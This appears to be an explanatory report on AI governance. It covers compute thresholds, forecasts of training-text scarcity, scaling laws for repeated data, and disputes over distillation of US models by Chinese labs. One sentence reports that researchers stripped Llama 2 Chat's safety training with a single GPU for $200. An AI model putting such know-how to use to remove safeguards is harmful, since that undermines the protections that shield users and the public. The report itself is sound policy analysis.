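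Hooker also objects that training FLOP leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompting, access to tools or choosing the best of several answers. These techniques are estimated to improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, which would cover the middle of that range but not the top. They did not expect these techniques to let a model skip several generations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) questioned that expectation, because a model below the threshold may match one above it if it uses enough compute when answering.

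Thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are hard to defend as measures of danger. Hooker notes that no government has justified either number and that scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict specific abilities. One existing model exceeded the American order's biological threshold sixfold without being clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler explain the numbers by comparing them with the largest models of 2024. A threshold of 10²⁶ covered only models larger than any then known, whose abilities nobody had seen, while 10²⁵ also covered the leading models of that year. This is a good reason to examine those models, but it does not show that danger begins at either number.

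A FLOP total depends on what is included, because some models send each token through only a few of their specialised parts and many products chain several models together. A developer could also avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler reply that small counting errors matter little when the compute of leading models grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals six months of growth. An error of that size is tolerable in a rough filter, but less so for a company whose legal duties depend on the count.

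Cohere adds that risk depends on how people use a model, and compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a live wire. Heim and Koessler largely agree, and think most AI rules should not depend on compute. The AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring and education. Cohere also warns that developers may keep their compute just below the threshold and improve their models in other ways. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. Sastry and colleagues respond that companies already have a very strong incentive to save compute.

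The main remaining disagreement is over dangerous models that fall below the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if the only duty is to register, a threshold that catches too many models only adds some paperwork. But a model that the threshold misses may never be examined, which could be a much more serious mistake. Hooker would instead examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on several measures of risk. This would adapt as models improve, but regulators would have to test every model before ranking them, which a compute threshold avoids. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a compromise, and it works only if the Commission learns about them in some way other than the threshold.

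### What the approach assumes

Compute governance depends on capability rising with training compute, at least among general-purpose models. Specialised models can be exceptions. AlphaFold 2, for example, surpassed people at predicting protein structures with less than 10²³ operations of training compute. For general-purpose models, Sastry and colleagues distinguish between a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year, and the frontier, which had been getting more expensive. Controls on compute can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it indefinitely. The delay may be enough if society uses it to prepare defences.

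A threshold also assumes that most of the compute behind a model's abilities goes into one large run. In 2024 this was nearly always true. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They therefore recommended counting only pretraining, although the AI Act's preamble also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, weakens the assumption because the usual count leaves out the stronger model's compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation as one way a developer could stay below a threshold.

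Finally, the training run must need a large cluster that an overseer can identify. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it infeasible to spread a run across huge numbers of scattered consumer chips, but they expected better methods to make it easier to divide one among several smaller data centres. After training, a few dozen chips can run a copy of a leading model. Changing a model can take even less. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. Sastry and colleagues want oversight to begin before or during training because regulators cannot find every copy of a model once its parameters have spread.

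## 2022 to 2026: Human-written text as the limit

Under the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year. The stock of human writing grows far more slowly, which made a shortage foreseeable. From 2022, researchers tried to work out when demand would overtake supply, and how much a developer could gain by training on the same text repeatedly. Scarce chips and cheaper ways of improving a model explain the slowdown in pretraining growth in 2024 and 2025 better than a shortage of text does.

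### Estimates of the text stock

The best-known forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), made separate estimates for all text and for high-quality text. For all text, it combined five rough models based on quantities such as the number of internet users and the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It put the total at between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ words, growing by about 7 percent a year.

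"Will we run out of data?" defined high-quality text as text that had passed some filter, such as peer review, editing or upvotes from readers. It counted the words in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30 to 50 percent of a good dataset, roughly their share of existing ones. This gave an estimate of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. The largest datasets already held 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50 percent a year, so the paper forecast that high-quality text would run out between 2023 and 2027.

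Two findings then raised the estimate of the stock. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and developers could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. In a revised *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock includes the value of repeated passes, so the number of distinct usable tokens is considerably smaller.

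To project demand, they averaged two forecasts. One extended the past growth of datasets. The other started from a forecast of training compute C and applied the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

D = √(20C/6).

"Will we run out of data? Limits of LLM scaling based on human-generated ..." (2024) projected that the largest training datasets would match the entire stock of public human-written text in 2028, its median estimate, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. It expected the stock to be about 400 trillion tokens by then. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on that much text would take 6 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² / 20, or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

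The stock of human-written text runs out sooner if developers overtrain, which means using more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. With five times the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute uses √5 times as much text, and the stock lasts until 2027. With 100 times the ratio, it would have run out in 2025. Meta came close to that higher ratio with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

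Villalobos and colleagues estimated that including social media and private messages could raise the stock of human-written text to 3 quadrillion tokens, but demand grows so fast that this would delay the point at which text runs out by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also be a grave breach of privacy. Paying people to write is even less promising, since ten million people typing all day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to turn to model-generated text, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token, so their forecast did not imply that progress would stop in 2028.

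A developer can also enlarge the model without adding text. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, when compute is split optimally between model size and text, limited size and limited text add almost equal amounts to the loss. An infinitely large model would therefore roughly halve the reducible loss. Reducible loss falls as C^−0.18, where C is training compute, so the same improvement with unlimited text would take around 50 times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model can be equivalent to up to 100 times more compute, after which it yields no further progress.

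### The forecast against the datasets of 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, pretrained its V4 models of April 2026 on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is about a third of the low estimate of the stock of human-written text, 100 trillion tokens, and a ninth of the central estimate, 300 trillion. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which implies that datasets have grown about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, they would reach the low estimate in early 2029 and the central one in late 2031.

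Two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and several leading developers do not publish their dataset sizes. Compute gives a second check. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written in autumn 2025, reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear until 2027. If compute grew fivefold a year from that level, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029 or 2030. Both checks suggest that the median date of 2028 was somewhat too early. Neither tests the estimate of the stock, which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

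The date at which usable text runs out also differs widely between languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets. If usable text were divided in the same proportion, the Chinese share of 300 trillion tokens would be about 4 trillion. Chinese laboratories also train their models on English text, but knowledge and style found only in Chinese sources may well be scarce already. Smaller languages reached the limit long ago. After filtering, a large web collection contains on the order of 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

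### The value of repeated text

Most early large language models saw each token once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models gain from repeated passes over the same data. The study first appeared in 2023, in time to influence the revised forecast. The researchers trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total and for up to 1,500 passes. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, and each pass covered a model's whole dataset in a new order.

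In the main comparison, every model of a given size processed the same number of tokens, so compute was equal and only the share of unrepeated text varied. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four passes. Training broke down at 44 passes over 4 billion tokens.

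They then replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens, D′. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass,

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

The formula assumes that a token keeps a fixed fraction of its value each time it is repeated. The researchers fitted the constant R\* to their runs, and a larger R\* means a slower decline. When R is much smaller than R\*, the formula reduces to U × (1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as new text. When R is very large, the exponential approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + R\*). The published value of R\* is about 15, which the table applies to one trillion unique tokens.

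| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 2 | 2 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.97 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 0.85 trillion |
| 8 | 8 trillion | 6.6 trillion | 0.65 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 0.38 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 0.08 trillion |
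| No limit | No limit | 16 trillion | 0 |

Repetition weakens training FLOP as a measure of progress, because the formula 6ND counts every pass in full. Forty passes over a trillion tokens use as much compute as one pass over 40 trillion but, by this estimate, improve the model no more than 15 trillion fresh tokens would. Repetition also makes training loss misleading, because the loss keeps falling as the model memorizes the text. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore measured loss on held-out text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues could use training loss because each token was new to the model.

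"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" applied a similar formula to excess parameters, on the reasoning that a model can be too large for the text available. The formula's constant was only about 5, which meant that extra parameters lost value faster than extra passes over the text. The paper therefore advised developers short of text to spend additional compute mainly on more passes. A direct test supported this advice. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for the ordinary Chinchilla split of 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 passes.

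Adding code to a small text dataset can also double its effective size. Models trained on data in which Python code replaced up to half of the text did as well on the natural-language tasks as models trained on text alone.

### Overfitting

The formula has loss leveling off but never rising, whereas real loss sometimes rises because of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs. They suspected poor regularization (measures that discourage memorizing) and argued that a developer could stop training before loss rises. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rose after too many repetitions, both in general pretraining and in fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

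Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built the harm into the law. They let each repeated token count in full and then added a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. P was 0.023 in the main experiments. A billion-parameter model that makes four passes over 20 billion tokens has N/U = 0.05 and R = 3, so the penalty is a negligible 0.003. With only 1 billion tokens, the penalty for the same four passes is 0.07, more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A more flexible version with four fitted constants matched the data even better. In it, each additional pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

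The two laws give opposite advice about what to do with spare compute. To compare them, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law recommended. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
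| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

They traced the disagreement to the basic constants in the earlier analysis, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's experiments. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff's own single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99 percent. With the fitted constants, the supposed rapid decline in the value of extra parameters disappeared, and the optimum under the older law also shifted to larger models and fewer passes.

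This makes the original advice doubtful, although the smaller model did have a slightly lower loss (by 0.017) in the direct test. That test used 50 times as much unique text as the one in the table, so the better choice may depend on how scarce the text is. Nobody has settled the question at the scale of a leading model.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Much of the harm from repeating text depends on the training recipe. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, pulls every parameter towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the standard setting cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. It made models worse when the text was not repeated, so it helped only once compute was plentiful relative to text. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting began to outperform the standard one at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

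Other researchers asked how best to pretrain on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Making more passes over the text and adding parameters in the usual way eventually led to overfitting. But with weight decay at 30 times the normal level, loss kept falling along a power law as the model grew, so they could extend the curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. They reached a still lower loss by combining the predictions of several independently trained models, known as an ensemble.

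With 200 million tokens, all these measures combined had a projected loss that the baseline recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model one-eighth the size, trained to imitate it, kept 83 percent of its benefit. The 5.17 figure is a projected limit rather than the result of a finished run, but it does show that part of the apparent text shortage comes from recipes designed when text was abundant and compute was scarce.

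In practice a developer rarely repeats everything. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more usual case, in which a small, valuable collection sits inside a large supply of ordinary text. In more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, on models of 101 to 805 million parameters, they mixed scarce German, Swahili, mathematical or high-quality text with plentiful English web pages. The number of passes over the scarce part is

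r = h × (total tokens) / (scarce tokens),

where h is its share of the mixture. The best r reached 15 to 20, far above the four passes that developers had adopted as a rule of thumb, because the fresh English text kept the models from memorizing the rest. For a 539-million-parameter model with 50 million German tokens, this meant a mixture that was only 1.9 percent German.

They also found that a developer can filter too strictly. After training on 30 billion tokens, a model that repeated the top 1 percent of documents had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, while one that used a wider band, reaching down to the top 10 percent, had a loss of 2.33. The best threshold loosens as compute grows, so estimates of how much "high-quality" text exists change with it.

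*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that many passes over a few hundred examples can work better than one pass over a much larger set when post-training a model on long written examples of reasoning.

### How far small experiments can be extrapolated

The experiments used far less data than the models they are supposed to inform. In the runs that Lovelace and colleagues used for their fit, the repeated datasets held at most 800 million tokens, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion is about 40,000 times that. The largest dataset that Muennighoff and colleagues repeated in their equal-compute comparison held 88 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's figure is still nearly 400 times larger.

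The constant R\* also varies between experiments. Lovelace and colleagues refitted it several times, and the table shows what each value implies for one trillion unique tokens.

| Runs behind the fit | R\* | Worth of 4 passes | Worth of 40 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 trillion | 8.7 trillion | 8.8 trillion |
| Lovelace, strong weight decay | 14.3 | 3.7 trillion | 14.3 trillion | 15.3 trillion |
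| Muennighoff, as published | 15 | 3.7 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Muennighoff, refitted | 38.7 | 3.9 trillion | 25.6 trillion | 39.7 trillion |

The value of four passes is nearly the same across the rows, but the ceiling varies more than fourfold. The first row is also the least reliable, because a law whose curve cannot turn upward fits those runs badly. The rule that a few passes over the same data are nearly as good as new data is therefore fairly safe, and Muennighoff and colleagues point to later work that successfully repeated pretraining data at the trillion-token scale, but the figure of 16 trillion is better read as an illustration.

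Small experiments may even underestimate how many times text can usefully be repeated. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, that the ceiling on useful repetition rises with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and reports the same tendency in tests on language models. If the ceiling were exactly proportional to the logarithm, it would be about 45 percent higher for a trillion tokens than for 200 million. Larger models lower the ceiling because they memorize faster. Frontier training uses both larger datasets and larger models, and no published experiment shows which effect is stronger at that scale.

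### Why pretraining growth paused

By autumn 2024, news outlets were announcing the end of scaling. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4.5 was the exception that shaped the debate. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after using about ten times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5.

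A lack of text probably did not cause this, because GPT-4.5 probably needed less text than existed. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies that its pretraining took 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would require 32 to 45 trillion tokens, well below even the low estimate of the stock. The same comment suggests that a model that activates only one in 32 of its parameters for each token might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter. That would raise the requirement to between 110 and 155 trillion tokens, more than the low estimate, but the commenter doubts that GPT-4.5 was nearly so sparse. OpenAI could still have lacked enough of the best text.

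In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line extended from GPT-4. This is weak evidence against a collapse in returns to pretraining compute. At least two of the Llama models were trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, so the line partly reflects what happens when models get larger without more training text. GPT-4.5 also came two years after GPT-4, and better methods alone should have lifted it clearly above a line that assumes no improvement in methods.

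Chips were scarce. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size people would have expected for GPT-5 based on past GPT generations, needed at least 200,000 of them. Scaling up the reported size of GPT-4's training run gives a much higher figure, about 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for three months. You thought such a run would have occupied around half of the company's chips and called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also had users to serve and experiments to run. One estimate put the share going to users at 44 percent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, but under either one, a single giant run would have displaced a lot of other work.

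OpenAI's engineers had to divide the GPT-4.5 training run among several clusters. The company's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, said the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

Serving costs are a weaker explanation. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, ten times its price for GPT-4o, and few customers will pay that for a modest improvement. But as Epoch AI points out, a developer can distil a very large model into a cheaper one, so a model that is too expensive to sell widely can still be worth training.

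The returns from post-training probably mattered more. When post-training still used only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, new methods for training models to reason made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, although the saving varies by benchmark and the estimate rests on limited data.

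OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI says it did not because experiments on a large model take more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have lacked suitable post-training data, meaning tasks on which a model can practise and be scored. If so, data did hold OpenAI back, but not the kind in Villalobos's forecast, which was about web text.

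Scarce chips and better returns elsewhere are parts of the same explanation. OpenAI could have enlarged both pretraining and post-training if it had unlimited chips, but its supply was limited, so different uses competed for chips, and pretraining offered the least improvement per dollar. If this explanation is right, the pause in pretraining growth should be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at one-hundredth the cost of pretraining would lose its price advantage after eight months, when it would cost as much as pretraining.

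Text could become the limit for a model with ten times GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. At the Chinchilla ratio, such a model would need about 100 to 140 trillion tokens, which is more than the low estimate of the stock of human-written text. An overtrained model would need even more. If laboratories have the chips for such runs but don't do them, a shortage of text will be a much more plausible reason than it was in 2025.

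## 2023 to 2026: Who can control the supply of training data

Governments would find it much harder to slow or steer AI by controlling data than by controlling chips. Copying data costs almost nothing. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of pretraining text would take up about 130 terabytes, which fits on fewer than ten large hard drives. Sastry and colleagues therefore rated data below compute on all four tests of whether an input is a good point of control, but they treated data as a single input, even though it comes from very different suppliers.

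| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Site owners see crawlers but not what happens to the copies | Only before someone copies it | Tokens, but not their quality | No, millions of sites |
| Expert work and RL environments | Contracts and payments leave records, but files are easy to hide | Until the supplier sells it | Hours and spending, but not usefulness | Some large suppliers, but entry is easy |
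| Outputs of strong models | Providers see every request but not its purpose | Until the answer leaves the provider | Requests and tokens | A few laboratories, plus anyone with an open-weight model |

### Published text

Copyright gives the owner of a text a claim against people who copy it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a group of authors sued Anthropic the following year in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 the judge in the authors' case, William Alsup, ruled that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, covered training a model on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a library of millions of pirated copies. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it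 to withdraw or retrain any model.

If a book has 100,000 tokens, $3,000 per book is 3 cents per token, and 33 trillion tokens would cost about $1 trillion. At that price, copyright would limit developers more than chips do. But Alsup's ruling lets a developer buy a copy of each book and train on it, so the settlement made piracy expensive while adding little to the cost of training. Other judges may disagree. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had shown too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence would often win.

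Site owners can act earlier, by keeping crawlers out. They usually use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of the sites behind C4 by the research group Data Provenance Initiative, found that within about a year new restrictions had fully closed off about 5 percent of all the tokens in C4, and more than 28 percent of those from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Such a company is the closest thing to a concentrated supplier of web text, and it can block requests, which robots.txt cannot do. But neither method removes copies already made, so both hurt newcomers more than laboratories that crawled the web years ago.

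Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Both duties also apply to open-weight models. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the most heavily crawled web domains and any commercially available models that generated synthetic data, but not individual works. A publisher may therefore learn that a developer crawled its site without learning which articles the developer took, and a regulator cannot tell from the summary how good the data was.

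### Expert work and RL environments

Developers increasingly pay people to make training data that the web does not contain. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several examples. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, which once relied on crowdsourced labelling, has moved towards experts with professional credentials. The startup Mechanize turns existing software into RL environments in which a model has to rebuild a complex program.

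The market is large, although its exact size is unclear. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, a marketplace for experts, was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and that Surge AI's revenue was around $1 billion. At Project Mercury's rate, $2 billion would buy 13 million hours, or the full-time work of nearly 7,000 people. The amount of expert work is smaller, because the revenue also includes the platforms' margins, work by non-experts and sales to customers other than AI laboratories. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

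This market has no equivalent of the export controls on chips or the reporting rules for large training runs. The EU's summary covers post-training data only in broad categories, which reveal little about what a model learns in an environment. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists buying RL environments, along with chip smuggling and espionage, among the ways Chinese developers acquire capabilities from the United States. A government could require American suppliers to vet their customers, but Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes data work as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet any demand at home. If so, withholding environments would raise costs for a while, whereas a country that loses access to lithography machines may need decades to replace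 them.

### How distillation works

A strong model can also supply training data. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. For each token, training reduces

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. If the teacher gives three possible tokens 70, 20 and 10 percent, the student aims for the same three numbers. A paying customer normally receives only the text, so the student trains on −log q(x) for the token that the teacher actually chose, exactly as in pretraining. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore considers "synthetic data" a better name for what most people now call distillation.

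Distillation saves compute because the student's developer obtains a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Even if each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around 1/25,000 of Chinchilla's training compute. But distillation does not remove the need to pretrain the student, which Alibaba had already done, and it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

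### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. The think tank SCSP, in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, puts the total Anthropic has alleged at about 45 million exchanges, but cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

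The US government took up the complaint in an April memo, and in July officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over its Kimi K3 model. Outside researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

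In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

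The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes the rest of their account harder to rely on.

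China defends distillation as a standard technique. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Chinese government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to use American models. The American companies accept much of this defence. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and laboratories routinely distil their own models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models. The remaining dispute is over access through false accounts and in breach of a provider's terms, which is a narrower charge than copying.

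### What a provider can do

The provider is the natural point of control because every request passes through its servers. It can verify customers, limit how much each account may use and close suspicious accounts. Per-account limits are weak, however. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

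A provider therefore has to find patterns across accounts. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want providers and cloud companies to share what they find, because the accused companies spread requests over many services and switch automatically when one blocks them. Proxies known as transfer stations hide where requests come from, but they also serve other customers, so SCSP warns that using one does not prove distillation.

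The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen data less useful. They note that distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such defences. A provider that suspects the wrong customer would also be giving worse answers to someone who had paid for legitimate use.

Even with perfect enforcement, developers could still train on the outputs of other models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to generate training data for others, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. People can run these models on their own computers, so no provider can cut off access by closing an account.

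### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing fits the second view better. On the ECI scale, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing had happened by the time the alleged campaigns were starting, and the gap widened again while they were running. These are approximate readings from a chart, though, and distillation could have begun earlier than the agencies know. The gap has since shrunk to 5 points, between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and the agencies say Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable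 5's outputs. SCSP concludes that benchmark scores cannot be used to distinguish the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

The quantities are also small. At a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's 45 million exchanges, which cover four companies, come to 450 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of DeepSeek's pretraining text. Such data can still matter a lot in post-training, where a few thousand good examples may teach a model how to set out its reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a useful head start at reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected similarly expects the loss of distillation to be a temporary setback. It expects independent laboratories to suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of data of their own.

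tilmanr and Schaeffer think the more useful question is how the gap would change if American laboratories slowed down. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs, they would slow down too once new teachers stopped arriving. If most of their progress is homegrown, they would catch up. The authors single out distillation because it may matter a lot and looks comparatively fixable. The evidence so far supports the second reason less well than the first, given how ordinary the traffic looks and how many other teachers exist.

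### Which data shortage could still slow progress

Forethought separates three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means the developer has too little of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data covers the right skills but doesn't demonstrate them well enough. A shortage of coverage means some skill is missing from the data, as when a developer has thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. Web text mainly supplies quantity, while experts and RL environments supply quality and coverage. Distillation can supply all three, but mostly for skills the teacher model already has.

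Coverage looks like the most serious shortage for now. Code is abundant, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment is worth running. Forethought adds that skills learned through RL still transfer only weakly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may need separate data for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay its automation.

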